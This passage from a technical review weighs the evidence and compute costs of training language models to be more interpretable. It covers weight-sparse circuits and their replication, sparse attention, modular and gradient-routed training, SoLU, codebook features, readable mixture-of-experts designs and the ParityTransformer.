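A replication in February 2026 confirmed much of the basic result on small models trained on simple English stories. The sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on two of three tasks. On the third, predicting whether a sentence ends in a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

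The replication also tested the pruning on a nonsense version of the task. The normal task is to continue a sentence about a named person with "he" or "she". In the nonsense version, the right answer was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate. The model had no reason to learn this rule, so the pruning must have created the behaviour by choosing which nodes to switch off. There are about 10⁸⁷ ways to choose 30 nodes out of 10,000, so some choices could easily succeed by accident.

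The real task needed only about 10 nodes, so circuit size is somewhat informative. But a small circuit for a real task can still misrepresent how the full model works. In the full model, one attention head attended to the person's name. In the pruned circuit, the same head attended equally to every token and still worked, because the remaining value channels were active almost only on names. Pruning also changed the meaning of some nodes, including one that responded to male names in the full model and to female names in the circuit.

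The clearest failure came from sentences with two names, where the right pronoun, "him" or "her", refers to the first person named. The pruning examples always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could succeed by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second. These rules give opposite answers when both people have the same gender. On such sentences, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, but many pruned circuits gave it a probability near zero. Pruning from different random starts produced circuits that followed different rules.

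Not all of these failures apply to the original study. The replication set the removed nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues used average activations, which might be more faithful. They also found that removing a circuit from the full model ruins its performance. Their prediction that a long list would confuse the bracket counter held in the full model too, which would be unlikely if the circuit were accidental.

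Still, Gao and colleagues concede that their circuits fall short of a stricter standard called causal scrubbing. Under this standard, replacing an irrelevant node's activation with any value it takes on ordinary text should not affect performance on the task. They found this much harder to satisfy than the test of freezing nodes at their averages.

The critique makes the benefit less certain, because some of the 16-fold reduction could come from sparse models being easier to prune into a circuit that does the task by accident. Settling this would require repeating the comparison with a stricter pruning method. The critique does not affect the compute estimate, because measuring a model's loss doesn't require pruning it.

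### Testing one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) take one nonzero weight in the full, unpruned model and ask whether they can briefly describe when it matters.

Their program sets the weight to zero and finds the places in a text where the predictions change most. A language model then looks at these places and writes up to 100 candidate rules as short Python functions, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*". To test a rule, the program switches the weight back on only where the rule applies and measures how much of the damage this repairs:

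recovery = 1 − (*L*_rule − *L*_full) / (*L*_off − *L*_full)

Here *L*_full is the loss of the intact model, *L*_off is the loss with the weight off everywhere, and *L*_rule is the loss with the weight on only where the rule applies. The program then tests the model with the weight on only where the rule does not apply. For a good rule, the first test repairs at least 75% of the damage and the second repairs at most 25%. The rule also can't apply to more than half of the text, which excludes rules that are nearly always true.

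In one of Gao and colleagues' models, the rule "*import* or *from*" almost perfectly describes where one weight affects the loss. Removing the weight raises the loss by 0.00042 nats. Restoring it only at those two words reverses the whole increase, while restoring it everywhere else reverses none of it.

If a language model writes 100 rules, one could work by luck, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim retested the best rule on new text. Their strictest measure requires a rule to work reliably across ten separate samples. The table shows the percentage of nonzero weights that passed.

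| Model | Same text | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (Gao and colleagues) | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The two models trained on stories give the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. The share of nonzero weights explained by a reliable rule is over six times as large in the sparse model as in the dense one. About 98% of the sparse model's weights are also zero and need no explanation, so its unexplained weights make up only about 1.8% of the total, compared with 98.5% in the dense model. The sparse model therefore has about 54 times fewer unexplained weights, mostly because it has fewer nonzero weights.

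Some of the gap in explained weights comes from the choice of test. A dense network spreads each function over many weights, so removing one has a tiny effect that is hard to measure. Its mechanisms could still be readable in other units, such as the features an SAE finds. The percentages also depend on which language model writes the rules, and at the 75% threshold they varied by up to about 30 points, but the order of the four models stayed the same.

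Even in the better sparse model, 85% of the nonzero weights failed the strictest test. This figure may be too pessimistic, because the rules are mostly based on one or two neighbouring tokens and can't easily express a condition such as "inside an unfinished string". Among the weights with the largest effect on the loss, about a quarter passed. But even a rule that passes only describes when a weight matters, not what it does.

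Together, the two studies support the claim that sparse training makes individual parts of a network easier to describe, even without pruning, but leaves most of the parts unexplained. This is a more modest claim than the circuit sizes suggest.

### Making only the attention sparse

A much cheaper method starts with a finished dense model. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, leave the weights dense and remove most of the connections between tokens. In ordinary attention, every token takes at least a little information from every earlier one. Their version adds a gate to each pair of tokens in each head, and a closed gate blocks the pair completely. Further training closes as many gates as it can while keeping the loss below a chosen limit:

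minimise the expected number of open gates, subject to loss ≤ τ

Training automatically puts more weight on closing gates when the loss is below τ, and more weight on prediction when the loss is above τ.

Draye and colleagues applied this to GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and to OLMo-7B, an open model with about 7 billion. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its attention connections and OLMo kept 0.44%. They set the loss limits slightly above the original losses, at 3.50 nats instead of 3.48 for GPT-2 and 2.29 instead of 2.25 for OLMo, though they describe the original performance as preserved. These gaps correspond to factors of about 1.1 and 1.3 in pretraining compute by the rough power-law conversion from loss to compute, far below the factor of 100 to 1,000 for weight-sparse training.

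The circuits became simpler too. When repeating a string of letters, the original GPT-2 needed 61 attention heads to account for 90% of its preference for the right answer, and the sparse version needed 9. Across tasks and both models, the sparse versions used 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections. Draye and colleagues ranked the components by their individual effects and kept the top ones, which is less likely to find accidental circuits than training thousands of switches. However, they tried two ways of disabling the other components and reported whichever gave the smaller circuit.

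Sparse attention also made it faster to trace how features affect one another across the network. On GPT-2, the time to produce one graph of these effects fell from hours to minutes. When the sparse model completed "The opposite of 'large' is", five attention heads carried most of the influence from the features for "large" to the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the original model.

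This shows where information moves, but not what the network does with it at each token. The MLPs keep their dense weights, so their neurons can be as hard to read as before, and Draye and colleagues had to train a separate network to break the MLPs' activity into features. The texts were short, at 64 tokens for GPT-2 and 512 for OLMo. Longer documents may need more of the connections that the method removes.

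### Linking a sparse model to a dense one

Another option is to leave the dense model unchanged and train a sparse one to follow the same steps. Gao and colleagues connect the two with bridges, which translate the activations of one model into those of the other before each attention block and MLP. A bridge works like an SAE whose features are the sparse model's activations.

The training has to make the translations accurate, and it also tests them in use by running the first few layers of the dense model, translating the activations and having the sparse model finish the prediction. It then does the reverse, starting with the sparse model and finishing with the dense one. Both results should match the dense model's own prediction. This is stricter than requiring the same final answers, because the two models have to agree at every layer.

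Gao and colleagues tried this with a four-layer dense model. They found a channel in its sparse partner that recorded the type of quote mark, changed the channel's value from double to single, and translated that change back to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. They also changed a channel that indicated whether a line of code should end in a colon. The dense model's output shifted in the expected direction, but less strongly, which suggests that the sparse channel captured only part of the mechanism.

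Some other evidence also suggests that sparse and dense models work in similar ways. The overlong lists that made the sparse bracket counter fail also made dense models of similar ability fail. Sparse and dense models also do badly on the same tokens, about as consistently as two dense models trained from different random starts. This second finding is weaker evidence than it sounds, because some tokens are hard for any model to predict.

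Bridges don't make the dense model less capable, because its weights don't change. They do require training a sparse partner, which would take a prohibitive amount of compute if the partner had to match everything a leading model can do. Gao and colleagues therefore suggest training it only on a narrow set of important behaviours, such as deception or refusing requests. They also hope to train a sparse model with roughly the ability of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and study it for mechanisms that might appear in larger dense models.

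### Why other sparse training saves compute

Sparse training can also save compute. *When Data Is Scarce* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) estimates that sparse language models can match the best dense ones with about 8 to 10 times fewer operations. This doesn't contradict the results of Gao and colleagues, because the two studies differ in how many weights are zero, how much text is available and how they count operations.

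Wu and colleagues get these savings with about 60% to 75% of the weights at zero. That leaves at least 250 nonzero weights in every 1,000, compared with one in Gao and colleagues' sparsest models. A neuron with 2,000 possible inputs would still be connected to 500 or more of them, which is too many to read. Wu and colleagues wanted to save compute and text, and they measured loss rather than interpretability. In their experiments, the benefits of sparsity levelled off or reversed at extreme levels.

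Their training method is also simpler. It starts with a random sparse network, regularly removes the smallest weights and adds the same number of new connections at random. It doesn't calculate how the missing weights should change, so it avoids the dense product that slows down Gao and colleagues' training.

Scarce text makes the dense model a weaker competitor. Wu and colleagues fix the amount of text and let each model go through it several times. Repeated text is worth less than new text, and they model its value as

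*D*′ = *U* + *U* · *R*\* · (1 − *e*^(−*R*/*R*\*))

where *U* is the amount of distinct text, *R* is the number of repeats after the first pass, and *R*\* sets how slowly repetition loses its value. They estimate an *R*\* of 4.4 for dense models and 6.9 for models with half their weights at zero. Sixteen passes through the same text are then worth about 5.3 times as much new text to a dense model and about 7.1 times as much to a half-sparse one.

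The savings also depend on the target loss. Wu and colleagues use the lowest loss that a dense model can reach on the available text with any amount of compute. Near that limit, a dense model needs a lot of compute for tiny improvements, so a network that uses the text slightly better can reach the same loss with much less compute. With 1.3 billion distinct tokens, they predict that a sparse network with 0.68 billion nonzero weights matches the best dense network, which has 2.6 billion, with about an eighth of the operations. They base these predictions on a formula fitted to 500 training runs, and the savings would probably be smaller with plenty of new text.

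The saving also depends on which operations are counted. The estimate of 8 to 10 times appears to count only multiplications by nonzero weights, which assumes that the processor spends no time on the zeros. If 60% of the weights are zero, counting every multiplication makes the sparse network's total 2.5 times larger and cuts an eightfold saving to about threefold. Wu and colleagues find that moderate sparsity gives the lowest loss at larger budgets under either count.

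Whether to count operations on zero weights matters far more for Gao and colleagues' models. Counting only the nonzero weights, about one in 1,000 in their sparsest models, would cut the number of operations by a factor of up to 1,000. On paper, these models might then need no more compute than dense ones, but training them on today's processors would take as much processor time as before.

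## What does it cost to divide a network into separate modules?

Whereas weight-sparse training removes connections anywhere in a network, modular training weakens the connections between groups of neurons, called modules, and leaves each module densely connected inside. If the modules barely affect one another, people might be able to study them one at a time.

In small image classifiers, penalties on the connections between modules have lowered accuracy by zero to about four percentage points. The resulting modules are easy to see in the weights but often don't have separate functions. Developers can also decide in advance which weights will hold which knowledge. Doing this in a language model with 254 million parameters slowed training by 6%.

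### Finding groups in the weights

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treat a network as a graph. The neurons are points, and the absolute value of each weight is the strength of a connection. An algorithm called spectral clustering looks for groups with strong connections inside and weak ones to the rest of the network. The score for a division into *k* groups is the normalised cut:

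n-cut = Σ (connection strength leaving group *i*) / (total connection strength at the neurons of group *i*)

Dividing the n-cut by *k* gives the average share of a group's connection strength that goes to other groups. Filan and colleagues use 12 groups, so an n-cut of 6 means this share averages one half.

A low score doesn't prove that training arranged the weights into modules. If a few weights are much larger than the rest, some clusters appear by chance. Filan and colleagues therefore shuffle the weights within each layer 50 times and check whether the trained network scores lower than the shuffled copies.

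To encourage modules, they add a penalty during training:

loss = prediction loss + 0.1 · (λ₂ + λ₃ + λ₄)

Here λ*ᵢ* is the *i*th smallest eigenvalue of the graph's normalised Laplacian matrix, and it is close to zero when the graph can almost be split into *i* disconnected pieces. They tried this with and without pruning on a network with three hidden layers of 64 neurons, which classified MNIST digits shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels. Pruning set 90% of the weights to zero by the end of training. The table gives averages over ten runs.

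| Training | n-cut | n-cut after shuffling | Standard accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.02 | 10.04 | 95.7% |
| With the penalty | 8.93 | 8.14 | 95.9% |
| Pruned | 7.11 | 7.43 | 93.4% |
| Pruned, with the penalty | 5.51 | 6.31 | 89.6% |

Filan and colleagues conclude that the penalty makes networks more modular with little loss of accuracy, but no row of the table shows both. Without pruning, accuracy didn't fall, but the trained networks were less modular than their shuffled copies, so the penalty had mostly changed the sizes of the weights, not their arrangement. With pruning, the penalty did change the arrangement. Seven of the ten networks were more modular than all 50 of their shuffled copies, up from four without the penalty. Accuracy in those networks fell by 3.8 points, which means they made over 50% more errors.

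A method that takes less computation changes only the starting weights. Filan and colleagues randomly gave each hidden neuron one of ten tags, then multiplied the weights between neurons with different tags by 0.6 and those between neurons with the same tag by 4.6. After ordinary training, fully connected networks were more modular and no less accurate. The method had much less effect on convolutional networks, the usual design for images.

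### Making long connections expensive

In a brain, a long connection takes up more energy and space than a short one. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing Is Believing*, imitate this with a method they call brain-inspired modular training. They give every neuron a position in space and penalise the total length of the wiring:

loss = prediction loss + λ · Σ *d*|*w*|

Each connection has a length *d* and a weight *w*, so a strong connection between distant neurons adds the most to the loss. A similar term covers the neurons' offsets. Gradient descent can get stuck with some long connections still in place, so every 200 steps the program takes the neurons with the largest total weights and swaps each with another neuron in its layer if this shortens the wiring. The neurons keep their connections when they move, so a swap doesn't change the network's output.

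Accuracy on full-size MNIST digits fell from 98.5% to 98.0%, a third more errors. On three artificial classification tasks, it stayed at 100%. Losses rose more on tasks that require exact numbers. When the networks learned mathematical formulas, the error rose by 28% for one formula and about elevenfold for another, though the latter error was still only 0.0013. In a two-layer transformer that learned a simple regression task, the loss rose by a factor of 2.5.

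Some of the modules matched the structure of the task. In the formula with the 28% rise, one output depends on two of the inputs and the other on the remaining two. The network split into two parallel parts, one for each output, and the split is visible in a drawing of the weights.

On another task, adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division by 59, the network formed three modules. Removing any one of them reduced accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. Liu and colleagues compare this to a majority vote, but three accurate voters would still get the right answer after losing one. Each module seems to supply part of the evidence for every answer, so nobody could explain an answer by studying one module alone.

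### Separate wiring without separate jobs

Visible modules may still make it easier to search for circuits. Nainani (2024), in *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, reports that the wiring penalty made automated searches more efficient. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, tested both whether modules make circuits smaller and whether they do different jobs. They measure how modular a layer is by the share of its squared weights that lie inside clusters:

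*C* = Σ *w*² (within clusters) / Σ *w*² (all)

Training then minimises

loss = prediction loss − λ*C*

With *k* equal clusters, random weights give a *C* of about 1/*k*. Calculating *C* takes one pass through the weights, so it adds little compute. Golechha and colleagues assign the neurons to arbitrary blocks of equal size before training, because starting from clusters found by an algorithm gave no lasting advantage.

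The penalty easily produces the intended pattern of connections. With four clusters, the *C* of Pythia-70m, a small open language model, rose from 0.24 to 0.97 after two passes through the fine-tuning data.

The effect on capability is less clear. Golechha and colleagues conclude that overall performance didn't fall on the models and tasks they studied, and a one-layer transformer learned modular addition perfectly with every component fully clustered. For GPT-2, though, they measured how modular each layer could become before performance got worse, so that test couldn't show a drop. A one-billion-parameter Gemma model did worse on chemistry questions with the penalty than without it.

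On CIFAR-10, the circuits for recognising each class had 61% more parameters in ordinary networks than in modular ones. The penalised connections make up only 0.37% of the network by Golechha and colleagues' count. Deleting them can't explain the difference, so the penalty must have changed how the rest of the network does the task.

To see whether the clusters did different tasks, they switched clusters off one at a time and also ran each cluster alone. In the modular CIFAR-10 network, one cluster was both necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks, but arbitrary groups of neurons in the ordinary network also specialised in classes. In Gemma, neither the modular nor the ordinary version had clusters for particular kinds of chemistry question. The GPT-2 results conflict: one test suggested that only one or two clusters could handle most examples, while in another no single cluster could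 make the right prediction for 80% of them. The latest version of the paper concludes that modular training gives smaller circuits but no more task specialisation.

Research on ordinary models gives another reason not to infer a difference in function from a difference in structure. Dutta and Gurevych (2026) had five Pythia models copy sequences of common or rare tokens and extracted 75 circuits. The circuits differed in structure, but the differences didn't correspond to differences in function.

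### Modules that arise from noise

A network can also become modular because modules make it more reliable. Suppose an output should depend only on the input *x*₁. An ordinary network may also send that output signals from *x*₂ and *x*₃ that exactly cancel. If every neuron is slightly noisy, the signals no longer cancel exactly, so keeping the inputs apart reduces the error.

Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, turn this into a penalty. If the noise on a neuron is proportional to its activation *h*, a connection of weight *w* passes on an expected squared error proportional to *w*²*h*². They therefore add the sum of these errors to the loss:

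penalty = Σ *w*²*h*²

A network with three hidden layers of 32 neurons was trained to compute four unrelated functions, each of a different input. With the penalty, the network separated into four channels, while an ordinary penalty on squared weights left the inputs mixed. Real noise also produced modules. In small networks, stronger noise made the modules clearer but also raised the test error.

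The main difficulty is the amount of training data needed. For a network to learn that an output doesn't depend on *x*₂, the training examples must be close enough together to show that changing *x*₂ has no effect. The number of small regions to cover grows exponentially with the number of inputs, *D*. Qian and colleagues estimate that the data needed grows roughly as *D* · *m*^*D*, where *m* is the number of regions along each input, and their experiments also showed exponential growth. If *m* is 5, going from four inputs to eight would take about 1,250 times as much data.

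Once there was enough data for modules to form, the networks coped better with noise than networks trained with the ordinary weight penalty. Qian and colleagues also found that modular networks generalised much better to new combinations of inputs, but they built those networks with separate channels from the start instead of using the noise penalty to form modules. When trained on two quadrants of a bell-shaped function of two inputs, a modular network usually got the other two quadrants right, while a fully connected network did much worse. In two or three of 20 runs, the modular network learned a different function that fitted only the training quadrants. Modular structure can therefore increase capability when the designer already knows how the task divides.

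### Choosing where knowledge goes

Developers often do know what they want to separate, such as hazardous biology from everything else. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, use this knowledge to control which weights each training example can change. In their simplest version, they replace a layer's activations *a* with

*m* · *a* + (1 − *m*) · stop(*a*)

where stop(*a*) has the same value as *a* but blocks the error signal that training sends backwards. The prediction is the same for any *m*. When *m* is 1, the example trains the layer normally, and when *m* is 0, no correction passes back through those activations.

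They first tried this on a network that compresses images of MNIST digits into 32 numbers and then reconstructs the images. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of the 32 numbers and 5 to 9 to the other. A separate decoder that saw only the half for 5 to 9 could not reconstruct the digits 0 to 4. This is a demanding test because a network trained on only one set of digits normally reconstructs the other set quite well.

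In a language model with 303 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed the token "California" to a single entry of the residual stream. Other tokens they had not routed, such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", also became associated with that entry, an effect they call absorption. Because of absorption, a developer who uses routing may not need to label every relevant example, whereas a filter removes only labelled text.

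*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) improves on this with selective gradient masking. The method reserves some attention heads and MLP neurons in each layer for the knowledge developers may want to remove. Text labelled as containing that knowledge can update only the reserved weights. On text labelled as safe, the model runs with the reserved weights set to zero, so it learns to work without them. Unlabelled text updates all the weights. After training, developers can remove the knowledge by permanently setting the reserved weights to zero.

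Shilov and colleagues trained the 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. As intended, the model was worse at biology than models trained on filtered text at any given loss on other subjects. The 6% slowdown in learning general knowledge is a compute multiplier of about 1.06. By the rough power law for ordinary transformers, that equals a loss about 0.35% higher at equal compute.

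The knowledge was also hard to restore. Bringing the loss back to that of an ordinary model took 92 million tokens of further training on biology text, the same as for a model trained with a strict filter. For a model whose knowledge was suppressed after training by a standard method, it took only 13 million tokens.

Reserving weights for a subject such as biology makes a model easier to analyse in a narrow sense. Developers know where most of the biology knowledge is stored and can test this by deleting those weights, but the weights are as hard to interpret as any others. Cloud and colleagues argue that developers don't need a full explanation of the model if they can control a limited set of safety-critical properties.

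### From toy tasks to language models

The structural penalties work best on tasks made of independent parts, and language rarely splits into such parts. Predicting the next word in a chemist's biography can require grammar, chemistry and dates at once. Separate modules for these would have to communicate, and penalizing that communication would probably raise the loss.

Splitting a layer also leaves exponentially less room for superposition, as Golechha and colleagues point out. If a layer has room for a trillion features, each of four separate quarters has room for only about 1,000. This loss should matter much more for a general language model than for a network that recognises ten digits.

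The high *C* in Pythia doesn't show that a language model can avoid this problem, because Golechha and colleagues clustered only the MLP weights of their general-text models. The modules could still exchange information through attention and the residual stream. They also fine-tuned already trained models instead of training modular ones from scratch, so the compute multiplier for a fully modular language model is unknown.

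Gradient routing has better evidence at scale. Cloud and colleagues used it to remove knowledge from a model with 0.7 billion parameters. With selective gradient masking, less of the unlabelled target knowledge leaked into the rest of the network as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. All of these models are small, though, and the 6% figure is for separating one subject. Separating many subjects could slow training more, especially if the subjects overlap.

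The method also requires developers to label at least some of the relevant text. A classifier can recognise an article about biology, but a model could learn to deceive from novels, news reports and history books, and it is much less clear which of those examples a developer should route.

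## What does it cost to give each internal unit a single meaning?

Gradient routing requires people to decide in advance which weights should hold which knowledge. Other designs leave that to training and change the network so that each neuron, expert or feature tends to respond to one concept. Their measured penalty ranges from none to about 14 times the training compute of a dense model. Much of the difference seems to depend on whether information can bypass the readable units. If it can, the model stays capable, but some of its computation remains uninterpreted.

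### Softmax linear units

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed little more than the nonlinear function in each MLP. Their function, SoLU, turns a list of inputs *x* into

SoLU(*x*)ᵢ = *x*ᵢ · *e*^(*x*ᵢ) / Σⱼ *e*^(*x*ⱼ)

The function multiplies each input by a share between 0 and 1, and the shares across the layer add up to 1. Large inputs get the largest shares and small inputs shrink to almost nothing, so (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A feature on a single neuron, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), hardly changes. A feature spread evenly over four neurons shrinks to a quarter of its size, from (1, 1, 1, 1) to (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). Training therefore favours putting each feature on its own neuron.

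Used alone, SoLU seemed to make neurons much easier to interpret, but the models performed like ordinary ones 30% to 50% smaller. Larger models lost more. Matching an ordinary model's performance would take a network roughly 1.4 to 2 times as large, and about 1.4 to 2 times the compute if the amount of training text stayed the same. The superposition argument implies a loss of this kind.

Elhage and colleagues then found that adding a LayerNorm after SoLU removed the loss in performance. LayerNorm shifts a list of numbers so that their mean is zero, then divides them by their standard deviation. With this addition, models from 10 million to 50 billion parameters performed like ordinary models between 0.95 and 1.05 times their size, which usually meant a difference of no more than 0.01 nats. Training slowed by less than 1%.

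To measure the benefit, some of the researchers spent a minute or two per neuron looking at passages that strongly activated it, without knowing which model it came from. They counted a neuron as interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, SoLU raised the interpretable share from about 35% to about 60%. In the largest model, which had 64 layers, the share rose only from 33% to 42%. They judged 60 neurons from each model, so that nine-point increase is about one standard error and could be chance.

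The LayerNorm probably restores performance by allowing superposition again. It divides the layer's activations by their standard deviation, which exactly cancels the denominator in SoLU, so the finished model behaves as if the function were just *x* · *e*^*x*. A spread-out feature that SoLU has shrunk is scaled back up whenever no single-neuron feature dominates the activations. One of the researchers checked this on a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", sorting about a thousand examples by hand. The neuron's weak activations were much more likely to come from unrelated text after the LayerNorm than before it. The check wasn't blinded, but the difference was large.

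Elhage and colleagues suspect that many features the model needs are harder to study in a SoLU network than in an ordinary one. Someone who looked only at the SoLU outputs could think they had seen all the features. The researchers later lost confidence in their own measure, because a neuron with one meaning when strongly active can have several when weakly active.

### Codes that are either on or off

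A unit that can only be on or off cannot carry extra information in weak activations. *Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) adds a set of learned directions, called codes, to each layer of already trained transformers. The modified network compares the output of an attention head or MLP with every code and replaces that output with the sum of the *k* codes closest to it in direction. The researchers then trained the network further so that it adapted to this restriction.

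They first tested this on an artificial language produced by a machine with 100 states. Each MLP layer had only 128 neurons, but the codes could distinguish individual states and even particular digits within a state, of which there are 686 combinations. When a code for a state was on, the machine was in that state 97.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.5% for the best single neuron.

This version allowed one code at a time in each codebook. The loss rose by only 0.09 nats, from 1.179 to 1.269, but the share of valid steps in the sequences the model generated fell from 96.8% to 63.7%. Allowing 128 codes at a time raised that share to 95.8%, but a person would then have 128 active codes to read at every point.

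The table shows the results for language models trained further on Wikipedia articles.

| Model | Loss (nats) | Next-token accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, 410 million parameters | 2.41 | 50.5% |
| Dense, 160 million | 2.72 | 46.8% |
| 410 million, codes on attention, *k* = 8 | 2.74 | 46.7% |
| 410 million, codes on attention, *k* = 64 | 2.55 | 48.4% |
| 410 million, codes on MLPs, *k* = 100 | 3.03 | 42.5% |

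With eight codes per attention head, the model performed about as well as a dense model with 2.6 times fewer parameters. Tamkin and colleagues call the drop modest, but that seems to understate it, since the restriction doesn't apply to the MLPs.

The codes affected the output as expected. When the researchers switched on the codes for football, the share of generated texts that mentioned football rose from 7.5% to 95%. They also report that codes detect simple patterns, such as years beginning with 2, with over 30% higher precision than the best neurons. But they chose these patterns by looking for codes that seemed easy to describe, which favours the codes. Some codes were also active in odd places, such as one that seemed to represent fighting but could be on at the word "the" and off at "quarrel" next to it.

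### Making experts readable

Mixture-of-experts models already contain many units that are rarely active. *Monet* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) increased the number of experts to 262,144 per layer. Storing that many separately would take too much memory, so it stores 512 first halves and 512 second halves and builds each expert from one of each.

They compared Monet with dense models trained on the same 100 billion tokens. The table gives average accuracy on eight multiple-choice benchmarks, with Monet's results taken from the better of its two designs.

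| Dense model | Accuracy | Monet | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 770 million parameters | 46.3% | 850 million | 45.3% |
| 1.3 billion | 48.4% | 1.4 billion | 47.8% |
| 3.8 billion | 52.0% | 4.1 billion | 51.1% |

Monet is up to one point less accurate despite having 8% to 10% more parameters. With five worked examples in the prompt, the gap at the largest size is 1.7 points. Monet also runs all the half-experts on every token and uses the routing scores only to decide which ones count, so it doesn't get the usual reduction in computation.

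512 experts share each half, which limits how independent their meanings can be. One expert that Park and colleagues label "Chemical Compounds" responds to the O in "HClO" and the SO in "SO2", but almost as strongly to the F in "Formula F2", which seems to name a mixture in an experiment. A label such as "letters in formula names" might fit better.

In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) first tested which design choices make neurons readable. They trained small transformers on written records of chess games, because the position on the board provides facts to check the neurons against. For each fact, they took the neuron that detected it best and calculated its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms. With a similar total number of parameters, a model with MLPs four times the usual width averaged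 0.53, and a model of the usual width with an SAE added averaged 0.45. Sparser activity usually helped too, but the sparsest models weren't always the most readable.

Their language model, MoE-X, therefore combines many experts with two changes that make activity sparser. Each expert uses a ReLU, which sets many of its neurons to exactly zero, and the router sends each token to the experts estimated to have the fewest active neurons. The router makes this estimate from the mean and spread of each expert's weights, without running the expert. Yang and colleagues report a better perplexity than GPT-2's, but GPT-2 dates from 2019. Choosing experts for their sparsity could send a token to an expert that predicts badly, and measuring how much this hurts performance would require a comparison with an ordinary mixture-of-experts model of the same size.

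### Computing directions instead of storing them

Monet and MoE-X leave the residual stream dense, so an expert can read anything in it. The ParityTransformer of Mack and colleagues instead puts a bottleneck before each MLP. The bottleneck rewrites its input vector as a sum of a few feature directions, and the MLP receives only that sum. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, each layer has about 33,000 features, of which 48 are active on any token.

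A learned library of directions would be large and slow to load. Adding one at every layer would increase the model from 1.3 billion to 4.5 billion parameters and make each training step about three times slower. The ParityTransformer instead computes each direction from the feature's number when needed.

For a residual stream 2,048 numbers wide, the program writes the feature's number with 22 binary digits. Each of the direction's 2,048 entries has a fixed mask that selects some of those digits. If an even number of the selected digits are 1, the entry is +1/√2,048, and otherwise it is −1/√2,048. With four digits, for example, the mask 1100 selects the first two digits of feature 1011. These are 1 and 0, so the number of 1s is odd and the entry is negative.

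Twenty-two binary digits allow 2²² = 4,194,304 different directions. Storing them all would take 8.6 billion numbers per layer, while the masks take less than 6 kilobytes.

The directions must also be easy to tell apart. The inner product of two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. For these sign patterns, it is the number of entries where the signs agree, minus the number where they differ, divided by 2,048. Parity makes it unnecessary to check all of the nearly 9 trillion pairs. Multiplying two features' signs entry by entry gives a plus where they agree and a minus where they differ. The result is the sign pattern of another feature in the set, whose binary digits are 1 only where the digits of the original two differ. So if every pattern except the all-plus one has nearly equal numbers of pluses and minuses, every pair of directions is nearly at right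 angles.

Mack and colleagues take their masks from an error-correcting code for which mathematicians have proved this balance. The numbers of pluses and minuses differ by at most 1 + 2√2,048, or about 91.5. Dividing by 2,048 gives

largest inner product ≤ 2/√2,048 + 1/2,048 ≈ 0.045

Any two of the 4.2 million directions are therefore within 2.6 degrees of a right angle. If the signs were random, a typical pair would overlap by about 0.02, but the largest overlap among the 9 trillion pairs would probably be about 0.16.

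The guarantee covers pairs of directions, but the MLP receives a sum of 48 of them. If all 48 features were equally strong, the other 47 would typically change the reading of any one by about 15% of its true value, and the guarantee doesn't rule out a change of more than 200%. It also doesn't cover what the directions mean. The researchers fix the directions before training and rely on the hypothesis that any large set of nearly perpendicular directions will acquire readable features if the network can use only a few at a time.

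The program chooses the active features in two steps. It first treats each entry of the residual stream as a feature and keeps 16 of them, then scores only the features linked to those 16 and keeps 32. In early experiments, up to 90% of the features stopped being used during training. The researchers fixed this by comparing each feature's score with its running average, so that features with generally low scores could still be selected.

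### Eight to fourteen times the compute

Mack and colleagues estimate that training a ParityTransformer takes 8 to 14 times as much compute as training a dense model. Their large ParityTransformer needed 20 billion tokens to reach a loss of 2.808 nats, while a dense model of the same size reached 2.828 after 3 billion, so the ParityTransformer used 6.7 times as much text. It also took 1.22 times as long to process each token. Multiplying the two ratios gives 8.2, the bottom of the range. The top matches the same product for their 203-million-parameter model. Better software could reduce the second ratio, because it measures time on a particular processor.

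The token ratio depends heavily on how the researchers trained the dense model. Developers normally lower the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights) towards the end of training, which makes the loss drop quickly. An earlier dense run, scheduled for 26 billion tokens, needed 6.8 billion to get within 1% of the ParityTransformer's loss. Using that run as the baseline would give a ratio of only about 3.6. The estimated ratio more than doubles with a dense run scheduled for 3 billion tokens.

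The compute gap might be even larger with a better baseline. The dense model was trained on only 2.3 tokens per parameter, while a common rule of thumb for getting the lowest loss from a given amount of compute is about 20. A smaller dense model trained on more text would probably have reached the same loss with less compute. The ParityTransformer was trained on about 15 tokens per parameter, much closer to the rule, although nobody knows whether the rule suits its design.

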